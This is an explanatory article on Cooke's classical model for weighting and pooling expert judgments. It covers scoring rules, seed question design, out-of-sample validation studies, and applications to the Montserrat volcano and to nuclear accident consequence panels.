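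So far each expert has had one weight for all questions, called a global weight. An item weight is specific to one question, and the analyst calculates it by multiplying the expert's statistical accuracy by their informativeness on that question. This works for target questions too, since informativeness doesn't depend on the true answer. Suppose two experts are equally accurate and, on average, equally informative, so that their global weights are 50% each. On one question, the first gives a wide range, with an informativeness of 0.5, and the second gives a narrow range, with an informativeness of 1.5. Their item weights are then 25% and 75%.

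Item weights let experts reduce their influence on questions they know little about. This helps only if they recognise those questions, which Nane and Cooke note they don't always do. An expert who is wrongly sure of an answer gets extra weight on that question. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, mentions anecdotal evidence that item weights work better when experts have had more training in stating probabilities.

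### Do the weights reward honesty?

An expert who knows the scoring formula might try to exploit it. A **proper scoring rule** prevents this by giving experts their best expected score when they state what they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other answer has a lower expected score.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 70%. If the reward equals the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, reporting 70% earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. Reporting 100% earns 0.70, so this rule rewards exaggeration. With the Brier score, where lower is better, reporting 70% averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 and reporting 100% averages 0.30. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe.

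In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the classical model gives experts a similar incentive to be honest on every question. In his reply, Cooke called rewarding individual answers and getting a good combined distribution "quite different" goals. He compared two imaginary forecasters, an example that Nane and Cooke use in slightly changed form. Each forecaster gives a probability of rain for 1,000 days, assigning 5% to 100 days, 15% to another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains on 5 of the 5% days, 15 of the 15% days and so on. For the second, it rains on only 1 of the 100 days in each group below 50% and on 99 in each group above. The second forecaster gets a much better (lower) Brier score, 0.09 against 0.17, even though it rained on only 1% of the days given a 45% chance.

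Cooke sees this as a reason not to weight experts by such scores. But the second forecaster is excellent at telling wet days from dry ones, and anyone who knew the forecaster's record could read "45%" as "almost certainly dry". The example counts against the Brier score only if users take the stated probabilities at face value, as in the classical model.

The classical model has a weaker guarantee, because its score is strictly proper only for average probabilities and only in the long run. Cooke's proof covers an expert who believes that the chances of the true answer landing in each of the four intervals are the same for every question, and that the answers are independent of each other. Over a long enough series of questions, this expert gets the best expected score only if those chances match the stated 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

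The guarantee does not cover each separate answer, so an expert can have the right averages without giving a single honest answer. Suppose an expert knows roughly where the answers to 20 seed questions lie. The expert gives one range that is far too high, one that is far too low and 18 that are sure to contain the truth, with the median deliberately too high in nine of the 18 and too low in the other nine. The counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1, and statistical accuracy is a perfect 1. An honest expert with sound ranges would average only about 0.5 in a long test, because the counts seldom match exactly by chance. Cheating this way requires knowing a lot, and the wide ranges reduce informativeness, so it is unlikely to be common.

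A more practical problem is that nobody scores the target questions, so an expert who wants stricter rules on a chemical can answer the seed questions honestly, earn a high weight and then exaggerate the danger on the target questions. Organisers can make this harder by mixing the two kinds of question and by choosing seed questions about the future, which experts may not recognise as a test.

The need for incentives also explains why analysts don't just use the weights that give the pool its best score. Cooke reports that on real data such weights are generally unrelated to how well each expert did. They would look arbitrary to the panel and might encourage experts to slant their answers. A version without a cut-off also lacks the formal guarantee, although a long-run guarantee matters little with ten questions.

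### Averaging distributions or quantiles

Once the weights are fixed, the analyst takes a weighted average of the experts' distributions. A simpler method is to average their quantiles, taking the 5% values, the medians and the 95% values separately. The two methods can give very different results.

Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1, another's is 10 to 11, and both get equal weight. Averaging the quantiles gives a 90% range of 5 to 6, where neither expert expects the truth to be. Averaging the distributions puts 45% of the probability on 0 to 1, 45% on 10 to 11 and, with the usual background range, about 0.5% on 5 to 6. The pooled 90% range runs from just above 0 to just below 11, which reflects the experts' disagreement.

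If the second expert had said 100 to 101, the averaged quantiles would have given 50 to 51, a range just as narrow. In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) proves that the variance of this average does not depend on how far apart the experts are. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) regard the extra precision as a possible advantage. Averaging quantiles gives the same mean as averaging probabilities, but always a lower variance. This can help if the experts' ranges are too wide or if the experts disagree only slightly.

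Cooke combined experts' answers to the seed questions of 49 studies in two ways, giving the experts equal weights each time. Statistical accuracy was below 0.05 in 28 studies when he averaged the experts' quantiles, but in only two when he averaged their distributions. Accurate and inaccurate panels looked much alike beforehand, so an analyst without seed questions would have no warning of low accuracy.

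Quantile averaging does suit some tasks. Suppose a panel has estimated how widely a cloud of pollution will have spread 10 km and 20 km downwind, and the analyst needs a figure for 15 km. The two distributions describe different places, so the gap between them does not reflect disagreement. Averaging the distributions can produce more uncertainty than there is at 20 km, which makes no sense if uncertainty grows with distance. Averaging the quantiles avoids this.

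Averaging only the experts' best guesses is riskier still. If three experts give 10, 12 and 1,000,000, the average is over 333,000. If their ranges are narrow, the median of the averaged distributions stays close to 12, because the third expert contributes only a third of the probability. In the 49 studies, the average of the experts' medians missed the truth by 1,472 times the true value on average, compared with 3.8 times for the median of the equally weighted distributions. A few very large errors account for most of that gap. The geometric means of the errors, which are less sensitive to them, were 0.63 and 0.43, respectively. Cooke (2026) warns in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that such errors may be common enough to keep an average from stabilizing as more forecasts are added.

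### Writing good seed questions

The seed questions determine the weights, so a poor set can favour the wrong people. General knowledge questions, such as Colson and Cooke's example of the population of Venice, are a poor choice. Experts do no better than other people on them, and their results don't predict how well they will do in their own field. An expert shouldn't know the answer to a seed question but should be able to reason towards a sensible range.

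The best seed questions cover the same subject as the target questions and have answers that will become available soon after the elicitation. In the Great Lakes study, the experts estimated the commercial fish catch, days of sport fishing and other figures for 2006 before official reports published them. The target questions covered the same figures in 2025, and what they would have been in both years if ships had never brought in invasive species. The seed questions therefore closely matched the forecasts for 2025. They were a much weaker test of how well an expert could estimate the figures without invasive species, and no real measurement could have tested that ability.

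Organisers can seldom wait for future data, so they more often use unpublished reports, confidential records or new analyses of existing data. If the subject is too new to have such data, they have to ask about a neighbouring one. When a known oyster parasite turned up in a species of oyster it had not infected before, organisers had no data on that combination, so they asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species. Researchers don't yet know how well experts' skill in one subject carries over to another, and Hanea and Nane call questions about past values in a neighbouring field a "last resort".

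Hanea and Nane want seed questions in exactly the same form as the target questions, because skill at one task may not carry over to another. In two studies they cite, experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how strongly two quantities were related. If the panel covers several disciplines, the seed questions need to cover each of them. Otherwise a pipe specialist could earn a high weight on pipe questions that would also apply to their answers about valves.

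Seed questions also need to be independent of each other. Suppose five of ten questions ask about different fish in one lake, and an unexpected disease kills most of them. An expert who didn't foresee the disease sets all five ranges too high, so one mistake is counted five times. If the other five answers fall within the ranges, three below the median and two above, the counts are 5, 3, 2 and 0 and statistical accuracy is 0.0006. If the analyst treats the five fish questions as one, the counts are 1, 3, 2 and 0 and statistical accuracy is 0.61.

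The choice of questions can matter more than the differences between experts. Nane and Cooke examined a 2018 ice-sheet panel in which 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. For each answer, they recorded where the true value fell in the expert's distribution, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Each expert's average was between 0.40 and 0.57, while the averages for each question ranged from 0.11 to 0.95. The experts tended to be too high or too low on the same questions, so a different set of questions could have changed everyone's scores at once.

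Analysts usually remove each seed question in turn and recalculate the weights. With ten questions, Cooke often saw the pool's statistical accuracy change by a factor of two or three when he removed one. The original advice was to use eight to ten questions, but Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 target questions.

Organisers can also spoil the test by sending out reading material that contains the answers, or by letting a specialist who helped write the seed questions serve on the panel. Hanea and Nane want organisers to publish all the questions and state the type of each seed question, so that readers can judge whether the test was relevant to the decision.

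## Whether performance weighting improves the estimates

Performance weighting nearly always scores better than equal weighting on the seed questions, but this is hardly a test, because analysts choose the weights to do well on those same questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared the two on seed questions in 33 studies. The performance-weighted pool had the higher combined score (statistical accuracy times informativeness) in all but one, and on average its score was 3.4 times as high. A fair comparison has to be out of sample, on questions that played no part in setting the weights.

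The true answers to the target questions would provide the best test of performance weighting, but they seldom become known. Researchers therefore set aside some of the seed questions, calculate the weights from the rest, and compare the performance-weighted and equally weighted pools on the questions they set aside.

### The first tests

In his 2008 comment on the classical model, Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies. Cooke checked half of Clemen's figures and confirmed them. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce at least nine wins 21% of the time, so the result is not significant. But 14 studies are too few to rule out a real advantage. Even if performance weighting did better in three quarters of all studies,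 a sample of 14 would contain nine wins or fewer about a quarter of the time.

Cooke also thought the procedure was biased against weighting. When an analyst removes a question, the experts who answered it badly gain weight, and the reweighted pool is then tested on that question. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, illustrates this with two experts who put the chance of a coin landing heads at 80% and 20%. Each expert's weight is proportional to the probability that their forecast gave to the observed tosses. After five heads and five tails, the weights are equal and the pooled chance of heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the pooled chance of heads rises to 68%, leaving only 32% for the missing tail. Removing a head likewise leaves only 32% for the missing head, so the pool does badly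 on all ten tosses.

The coin example depends on the tosses coming out even. If a fair coin happened to land heads seven times in ten, the same procedure would make the weights look better than they would on new tosses. When a score adds up results question by question, these errors cancel over many samples. Statistical accuracy depends on all the answers together, so these errors may not cancel. Clemen's procedure may therefore have been biased, but the coin example doesn't prove it.

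Cooke's own test used 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions each. He split each study's questions in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. That would happen by chance about once in 800 times if the comparisons were independent, but they weren't quite, since each study supplied two comparisons with the same experts.

Other researchers got mixed results. Lin and Cheng, who also removed one question at a time, found performance weighting significantly better in an analysis of 28 studies but not in a later analysis of 40. Colson and Cooke report large differences between some of Lin and Cheng's figures and the published ones. In 2014 Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani tried every possible split of the questions in 62 studies, and performance weighting did better in 45.

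### The 80/20 split

Dividing the questions between setting the weights and testing the pool involves a compromise. Weights set on few questions depend mostly on luck and don't resemble those the panel used, but a test with few questions has little power to distinguish a good pool from a bad one. In 2013 Cooke recommended using fewer than half the questions for the weights and keeping at least eight for the test. In 2017 Colson and Cooke used 80% for the weights and 20% for the test, because this made the weights more stable and closer to those of the full study.

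With ten seed questions, the analyst sets the weights using eight and tests on the other two. There are 45 ways to choose the two, so the analyst runs all 45 tests and averages the scores. The study counts as one win for the method with the higher average combined score.

Weighting won in 26 of the 33 studies. Colson and Cooke also published the results for other splits, which show how much the choice matters:

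| Share of questions used to set the weights | Wins for weighting, out of 33 | Probability of at least this many by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 19 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 20 | 0.15 |
| 40% | 20 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 22 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 24 | 0.007 |
| 70% | 26 | 0.0007 |
| 80% | 26 | 0.0007 |
| 90% | 25 | 0.002 |

Weighting is ahead in every row, but when the weights are based on 20% to 40% of the seed questions (two to four questions out of ten), the lead could easily be luck. We would expect this if weights help only when they are based on enough questions.

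*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) repeated the 80/20 test on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Weighting did better in 42 of the studies, a result with about a two in ten million probability of happening by chance. The 49 studies include the earlier 33, so this is not a separate test. If the earlier results didn't change, weighting did better in all 16 of the added studies.

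Most of this evidence comes from people close to the method. Cooke co-wrote both papers about his own model. Mazzuchi co-wrote the second paper and the 2014 analysis, whose software Colson and Cooke reused after correcting some errors. The panels come from analysts who chose to use the classical model. But Cooke has put the data online, so sceptics can run their own tests. Some outsiders have done so, and not all of them side with Clemen. According to Cooke and colleagues, Wilson and Farrow found that equal weighting did worse in the older studies but doubted that experts' performance was a lasting trait.

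### Narrower ranges, lower accuracy

Performance weighting gets a higher combined score than equal weighting because its ranges are narrower, even though its statistical accuracy is lower. In the 49 studies, the performance-weighted pools had an average out-of-sample statistical accuracy of 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weighting. Cooke and colleagues consider this a modest loss and conclude that the classical model makes estimates more informative "without sacrificing statistical accuracy".

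It is easier to judge the loss by working out what imaginary experts would score on a test of two questions. If the misses fall evenly on both sides, the average scores are:

| How often the expert's 90% ranges contain the truth | Average statistical accuracy on two questions |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.56 |
| 80% | 0.48 |
| 60% | 0.33 |

The equal pools were close to ideal by this measure. A pool would score 0.43 if its 90% ranges contained the truth about three quarters of the time. This is only a rough guide, since some studies had more than two test questions and misplaced medians also lower the score. Still, the truth will probably fall outside a weighted pool's ranges more often than their stated probabilities imply.

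Performance weighting loses some accuracy but gives much narrower ranges. In the 33 studies, the weighted pools were about twice as informative as the equal ones when at least half the questions were used to set the weights, so their 90% ranges were roughly half as wide. Multiplying this gain by the loss of accuracy gives 2 × 0.43/0.54, or about 1.6, which is close to the average advantage of 1.63 that Cooke and colleagues found in the combined score.

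Whether the weighted pool's narrower ranges justify its lower statistical accuracy depends on the decision. In the combined score, doubling informativeness offsets halving statistical accuracy, so a pool with a statistical accuracy of 0.3 and an informativeness of 1.0 ties with one that scores 0.6 and 0.5. An engineer who sets the height of a flood wall from the 95% quantile might prefer the equal pool, because a range that is too narrow could make the wall too low to stop a flood. An official choosing between two research programmes might prefer the weighted pool if the equal pool's ranges are too wide to distinguish the programmes.

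Performance weighting helps most when the panel includes someone who is very good at stating uncertainty. Its advantage in the combined score averaged 2.1 in studies where the best expert had a statistical accuracy above 0.5, and 1.2 in the others. The numbers of experts and seed questions made much less difference. In a study of fistula, all eight experts scored poorly. Cooke suspects that one of them did well on one or two questions, received most of the weight and then did badly on the full set.

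A good score on the seed questions doesn't guarantee a good score out of sample. In the "San Diego" study, the weighted pool had a combined score of 0.61 on the seed questions, against 0.36 for the equal pool, but it scored less than half as much as the equal pool in the 80/20 test. In the "Nebraska" study, the weighted pool did worse than the equal pool on the seed questions but better out of sample. Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts run the test on their own panel and consider equal weights if performance weighting is ahead only on the questions used to set the weights. With two or three test questions at a time, though, the result for a single panel will be uncertain.

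### Errors in the best estimates

Experts' ranges can be useful even to users who want only a single number. Cooke and colleagues describe a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the equally weighted and performance-weighted pools, which combine the experts' ranges, were both close to 200.

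The researchers made the same comparison for 570 seed questions. On average, the error from averaging the experts' medians was 1.65 times that of the weighted pool's median and 1.46 times that of the equal pool's median. If averaging the medians gives an error of 100, the weighted pool's error is 100/1.65 = 61, a reduction of 39%, and the equal pool's is 100/1.46 = 68, a reduction of 32%. The researchers incorrectly report these as a "65% reduction in prediction error" and a 46% reduction.

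Switching from equal to performance weights reduces the error from 68 to 61, or by about 12%. Most of the overall improvement comes from asking experts for ranges and averaging their distributions, which requires no seed questions.

The 12% may also be too high, because the same questions set the weights and measured the errors. Cooke mentions an older comparison that found no significant difference between the two pools' medians. The 2014 analysis does support a real gain, because the weighted pool's median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million out-of-sample predictions. However, those predictions come from repeatedly splitting the same 62 sets of questions, and each extra question doubles the number of splits, so the studies with the most questions dominate the result.

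### How stable the weights are

Even if weighting helps on average, the weights in a particular panel may depend largely on luck. For the 2018 ice-sheet panel, an 80/20 test calculates the weights from 13 of the 16 seed questions, and there are 560 ways to choose those 13. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 versions. For seven of the eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 1, so the same person could determine the whole result or have no influence, depending on which three questions the analyst left out.

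Removing a single seed question can greatly change the experts' weights. A European and American panel on how radioactive material spreads through the air had eight experts and 23 seed questions, far more than most panels. With all the questions included, one expert had 77% of the weight and another had 23%. When Cooke removed one question at a time, the first expert's weight ranged from 41% to 100%, and the second's from 0% to 59%.

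Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the out-of-sample tests validate "the performance weighting method, but not a specific [performance-weighted] combination". A sponsor can therefore cite the 42 wins as a reason to use the method, but not as proof that the right two people on its own panel got the weight. It makes sense to publish the equally weighted result as well, since the instability doesn't matter if both results lead to the same decision.

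Instability is hard to avoid with ten questions. Cooke calculated how often the statistical accuracy score would rank two imaginary experts in the wrong order. One expert's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time, and the other's contain it only 60% of the time. The second expert scores higher in 24% of tests with five questions and 14% of tests with ten.

### Whether experts really differ

Equal weighting would be the obvious choice if the differences in experts' scores were just luck. Cooke and colleagues call the idea that they are luck the random expert hypothesis, and test it by scrambling the answers. If 15 experts have answered ten seed questions, a computer randomly reassigns the 15 answers to each question, so that each scrambled expert ends up with answers from many different people. The individual scores change, but the equally weighted pool stays the same because it doesn't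 depend on who gave which answer. If the original differences were luck, the real panel should look like a typical scrambled one.

The researchers scrambled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. They compared the real and scrambled panels on several measures, including the experts' average, highest and lowest statistical accuracy and how much it varied. The real panel's average accuracy exceeded 95% of the scrambled averages in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected by chance. The best experts in the real panels also tended to be more accurate than the best in the scrambled panels, and the worst tended to be less accurate. If the random expert hypothesis were true, the probability of average accuracy this high across all the studies would be about 3 in a trillion.

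This is strong evidence that experts have consistent habits, at least while they answer the seed questions. Someone whose ranges are too narrow on one question tends to make them too narrow on the next. The test can't distinguish a lasting trait from a problem that affects one person all day, such as tiredness or misunderstanding quantiles, since scrambling would spread out the effects of both.

Experts don't differ in every panel. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the random expert hypothesis might be true in about a fifth of the studies (10.6 of 49). They add up the p-values, as if each were the probability that the hypothesis is true for that panel. But p-values average 0.5 when a hypothesis is true, so the same total could come from about 21 panels whose experts don't really differ and 28 with p-values near zero.

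The researchers then argue that if equal weights were at least as good as performance weights, the random expert hypothesis would have to be true. Since it is false, they conclude that performance weights must be better. This doesn't follow, because experts can differ while the weights are too inaccurate to make use of the differences.

Suppose two experts make independent errors, with an average squared error of 100 for the first and 150 for the second. The best weights, 60% and 40%, give the combined estimate an average squared error of 0.6² × 100 + 0.4² × 150 = 60. Equal weights give 62.5, so the best weights reduce the average squared error by only 4%. Suppose instead that a short test leads the analyst to give one expert 85% of the weight. The average squared error is then 76 if that expert is the better one and 111 if not. Equal weights would therefore have been better even if the test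 had identified the better expert.

*Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013) also starts from the problem that groups seldom recognise expertise fully and that bias or correlated errors can distort the weights, so unequal weights aren't clearly better than a plain average. The case for performance weights therefore depends on the out-of-sample tests, which support them, but far less strongly than the scrambling test supports the claim that experts differ.

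### From seed questions to target questions

All the tests described so far use some seed questions to predict others, but the panel is meant to answer the target questions, which may be quite different. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argue that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, mainly because it is so hard to measure how much an expert knows about a subject.

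Rae and Alexander (2017) summarise the dispute in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*. In Bolger and Rowe's view, the seed questions mainly test how well people describe probabilities, so someone who knows little but is aware of it can outscore a specialist whose estimates are closer to the truth but whose ranges are too narrow. They see no reason to think this advantage carries over to the target questions. Cooke answers that the weights are meant to reward people for stating their uncertainty well, not for being close to the truth, and sees no reason why that skill should not carry over. In his reply, also called *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), he objects that Bolger and Rowe ignored the large body of public data on experts' performance.

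The out-of-sample wins answer part of the objection, because they show that something useful carries over from one seed question to another in the same field. They can't show whether it also carries over to questions of a different kind. Target questions often are of a different kind, because organisers can write seed questions only where someone has data, and they need a panel where nobody does. Bolger and Rowe's specialist is also a realistic case, because in the classical model narrow ranges hardly make up for misses.

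Bolger and Rowe call for experiments to settle the matter in the subtitle of their rejoinder, *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015). In one possible experiment, researchers would ask experts ordinary seed questions, then harder questions like those a real panel faces, except that the correct answers would be known a year later. The researchers could then check whether weights from the first set improved the estimates on the second.

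In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues used data from a four-year forecasting tournament on world events run by a US intelligence research agency. The 150 participants, who included self-taught enthusiasts and intelligence analysts, worked in groups of about ten. From the third year, the researchers put the previous year's best performers in a separate group without telling them, which let the researchers test whether past results predict future ones. They argue that past performance can be a useful guide.

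Colson and Cooke also cite the same tournament in support of their method. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, selected a small group of "superforecasters" by their results, in effect giving about 98% of its participants no weight. But that team had more than 3,000 people to choose from, and the tournament asked hundreds of questions. A panel of ten experts with ten seed questions provides much less data for choosing among experts. The tasks also differ, because tournament participants forecast whether events would happen, while experts in the classical model give ranges for quantities.

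Hemming, who explains to ecologists how to add performance weights to a panel that discusses its estimates, warns that weighting may not improve the estimates. In Hemming's view, seed questions are useful mainly because they show which pool best represents the uncertainty, and sometimes that will be the equally weighted one. By this argument, seed questions are worth writing even for sponsors who doubt the weights, since the answers also show when a whole panel is overconfident.

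### Rare accidents

Rae and Alexander raise a more basic doubt about whether expert estimates of safety risks are valid at all. They focus on major accidents, which are too rare for past statistics to be a good guide. People become good at a task by getting clear feedback, which such rare accidents don't provide. Experts may have seen a few similar cases, but these can mislead them if the next accident has a different cause. They may then give narrower ranges than other people without being any more accurate.

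The research on this is also weak. Rae and Alexander cite a review by Rowe and Wright of eight other studies that compared experts' and lay people's judgments of risk. Those studies measured only whether the two groups' estimates differed, not whose were more accurate. In a separate experiment, insurance underwriters did slightly better than lay people, but they were estimating death rates that they saw in their daily work.

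Track records can't settle which expert to trust about very rare events. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a serious accident at a certain type of plant at 1 in 1,000 a year and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. Over ten years at ten such plants, the chance of seeing no accident is about 90% if the first expert is right and 99% if the second is. A decade without accidents would therefore give the organisers almost no reason to trust one expert over the other. They can ask seed questions about more common events, such as minor leaks, but then they have to assume that experts who are good at estimating those are also good at estimating serious accidents.

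Rae and Alexander accept that experts deserve special weight where they understand the physical causes well, as when an engineer calculates whether a bridge will hold a load. They also accept that averaging several estimates nearly always helps. They find no evidence that more complicated ways of combining estimates do better, and they worry that elaborate methods make people more confident without making the estimates more accurate. Their examples are mainly techniques such as fuzzy logic and neural networks. They treat the classical model as an unresolved controversy and don't examine its out-of-sample results.

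One recommendation for rare accidents is that experts describe the sources of risk, the existing safety measures and the strength of the evidence, and that nobody treat their figures as measurements. A panel can do this and still give numbers. If two experts disagree by a factor of ten because one of them assumes that a backup pump will work, the sponsor can have the pump tested.

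## Weighted panels for a volcano, nuclear accidents and dams

Governments have used weighted panels for rare and serious dangers. One panel advised on an erupting volcano for more than 17 years, long enough to produce a series of forecasts that could be compared with later events.

### The Montserrat volcano

In 1976 the authorities on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe ordered a major evacuation around a volcano showing signs of unrest. The evacuation lasted several months, but the feared eruption never came. Scientists had quarrelled in public about the danger, and their field lost credibility. This episode led Aspinall and Gordon Woo to suggest in 1994 that volcanologists use the classical model in a crisis, as Aspinall recounts in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment in Volcanic Eruptions* (2006).

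The next crisis began in July 1995, when the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat became active after 400 quiet years. About 12,000 people lived on the island, a British territory. A dome of stiff lava grew on the volcano. When parts of such a dome collapse, they can set off pyroclastic flows, fast avalanches of hot gas and ash that kill almost everyone in their path. The authorities eventually evacuated about 60% of the island, according to *Risk assessment at the Soufrière Hills volcano, Montserrat* (Aspinall, Sparks and Wadge, 2009).

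Early on, officials wanted to know whether and when to issue warnings, restrict travel or evacuate people. Resources for the Future (2010), a research institute where Cooke was a senior fellow, reports that a group of volcanologists gave the officials useful guidance within two hours, including the percentage chance of a violent explosion.

The organisers had written the seed questions in a hurry during the first weeks. One was about the share of volcano deaths worldwide caused by pyroclastic flows, and another was about the cost of a well-known evacuation. These questions tested whether people could reason about volcanic hazards rather than whether they could predict what this volcano would do. More than 70 scientists and support staff eventually took the test, and the best performer's weight was 48,000 times the worst's. Analysts can narrow such a gap by calculating statistical accuracy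 as if there had been fewer seed questions. Counting each question as a third of one reduced the ratio to 27 to 1. Aspinall says people who commission a panel often find such weights easier to accept. The pooled ranges also become wider, because more of the extreme answers count.

Another reason not to rely heavily on the weights was that they were based on so few seed questions. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) lists two sets of results for Montserrat, one with 11 experts and eight seed questions and the other with 77 experts and only five. In both, the best cut-off gave all the weight to one person. With five questions, a clearly worse expert will often outscore a better one, as Cooke's calculation in the previous section showed.

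In March 1997 the Montserrat Volcano Observatory surveyed 15 scientists and published the results in its *Overview of the Eruption at Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (1997). On average, they expected the eruption to last 2.4 years, with an upper limit of about 50 years. The observatory called the method experimental and warned readers not to take the average literally. The eruption was still producing lava, with pauses, in early 2010, so its actual length was within the range but far above the average. Early assessments had put the chance of a significant explosive eruption at 10%, and one occurred on 17 September 1996. The scientists had not recognised the build-up as it happened.

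In June 1997 part of the dome collapsed, and the resulting flow killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone, which the authorities had already closed. The deaths show that even a correct warning doesn't protect people who are still in the danger area, but they don't show that the zone was too small.

### From probabilities to casualties

That December a panel appointed by the British government made the first comprehensive risk assessment. The panel later became a standing committee and usually met every six months. Aspinall and Wadge (2015), who were members, describe its work in *Risk assessment case history*. At each meeting the experts considered about 10 to 30 scenarios, such as a large dome collapse or a sideways blast, and estimated how likely each was in the next year. In one typical question, they estimated the probability that the next significant development would be a return of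 flowing lava. Their pooled answer was 34%, with a range from 6% to 66%.

Analysts then used these probabilities in a simulation. In each run, a computer picked events at random according to the experts' distributions, worked out which inhabited areas they would hit, and used census figures to estimate deaths. After many runs, the analysts could plot the chance of at least one death, ten deaths, 100 deaths and so on. They could also rerun the model with people moved out of an area, and in 2001 they did this to show officials how much a larger exclusion zone would reduce the risk. The committee also told people in each area their individual risk, for example a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed by the volcano in the next year, and compared it with more familiar dangers.

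It is hard to tell how much these figures influenced decisions. Officials changed the zone boundaries many times, and Aspinall and Wadge report that most changes were in line with the assessed risk, but few, if any, can be traced to specific advice from the committee. The observatory gave the daily guidance, and officials never formally explained their reasons to the committee. Nobody had decided what level of risk was tolerable, so a figure such as 1 in 1,000 didn't require any particular action. Still, several later flows travelled so far towards populated areas that they could easily have killed people if officials had not updated the access restrictions. When Aspinall and Wadge wrote their account, the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997.

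### The forecast scores

The committee's members scored its forecasts with the **Brier skill score**, which compares a panel's Brier score, *B*, with the score of a simple baseline forecast, *B*₀:

skill = (*B*₀ − *B*) / *B*₀

A perfect panel has a skill of 1, a panel that matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and a worse one has negative skill. In weather forecasting, the usual baseline is to forecast the event's long-run frequency every time. If it rains on 20% of days, the baseline's Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.12 has a skill of (0.16 − 0.12) / 0.16 = 0.25.

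On Montserrat, 84 of 110 forecasts (76%) had positive skill, meaning that they did better than an "uninformed" forecast. For the 75 forecasts that the members classed as life-critical, the reported success rate is 83%, but Aspinall's slides list 61 successes, which is 81%. The 14 failures included "some important 'life threatening' scenarios". Aspinall adds the word "cautious", which may mean that the panel had set those probabilities too high. If so, the errors could have kept people out of their homes unnecessarily, but they were safer than underestimates.

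The 110 forecasts are also not independent tests, because a committee that meets every six months and looks a year ahead will often forecast the same months twice. One quiet spell can then count as two successes. The result would have been more convincing if an outsider had scored the forecasts against a baseline fixed in advance. Aspinall and Wadge add that no event surprised the scientists or exceeded the size they had considered possible. This is encouraging, but a panel can avoid surprises by considering a wide range of possibilities.

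### Nuclear accidents

In the 1990s the European Commission and the NRC each had a computer program for predicting the consequences of a nuclear accident, including deaths, evacuations and land that people could no longer use. Both programs, the European COSYMA and the American MACCS, needed many inputs that nobody knew precisely, such as how fast radioactive particles settle on grass. To find out how uncertain this made the results, the two organisations brought together eight panels of American and European experts, described in *Probabilistic Accident Consequence Uncertainty*. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the panels' subjects ranged from the spread of material through the air to radiation doses and cancer.

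*Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) sets out the method the project produced. The experts first met for training, typically for two days. Two analysts, one who knew probability and one who knew the subject, then interviewed each expert separately, usually for two to three hours. The experts also explained their reasoning in writing. The organisers published the experts' names and estimates but not who gave which estimate, so that someone who worked for a company, for example, could disagree with its official position.

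Each question described an imaginary measurement and stated which conditions were fixed. Suppose a question about airborne particles specified that clouds covered five eighths of the sky. An expert might object that high and low clouds let through different amounts of sunlight. The analyst would reply that the clouds' height was unknown, so the expert's range should allow for both.

Cooke and Goossens later compared performance and equal weighting on seven sets of seed questions from the project:

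| Subject | Experts | Seed questions | Accuracy, performance weights | Accuracy, equal weights | Informativeness, performance weights | Informativeness, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread through the air | 8 | 23 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.09 | 0.86 |
| Settling in dry weather | 8 | 14 | 0.52 | 0.001 | 1.34 | 1.18 |
| Settling in rain | 7 | 19 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Uptake by animals | 7 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 2.70 | 1.78 |
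| Dose inside the body | 8 | 55 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Early health effects | 9 | 15 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Movement through soil | 4 | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.02 | 0.97 |

These scores come from the same seed questions that set the weights, so they favor performance weighting. The poor scores for equal weighting are stronger evidence, because equal weights don't depend on the seed questions. In three of the seven sets, the equally weighted pool's statistical accuracy was 0.001 or lower. For settling in rain, performance weighting produced a less informative pool than equal weighting, which is unusual.

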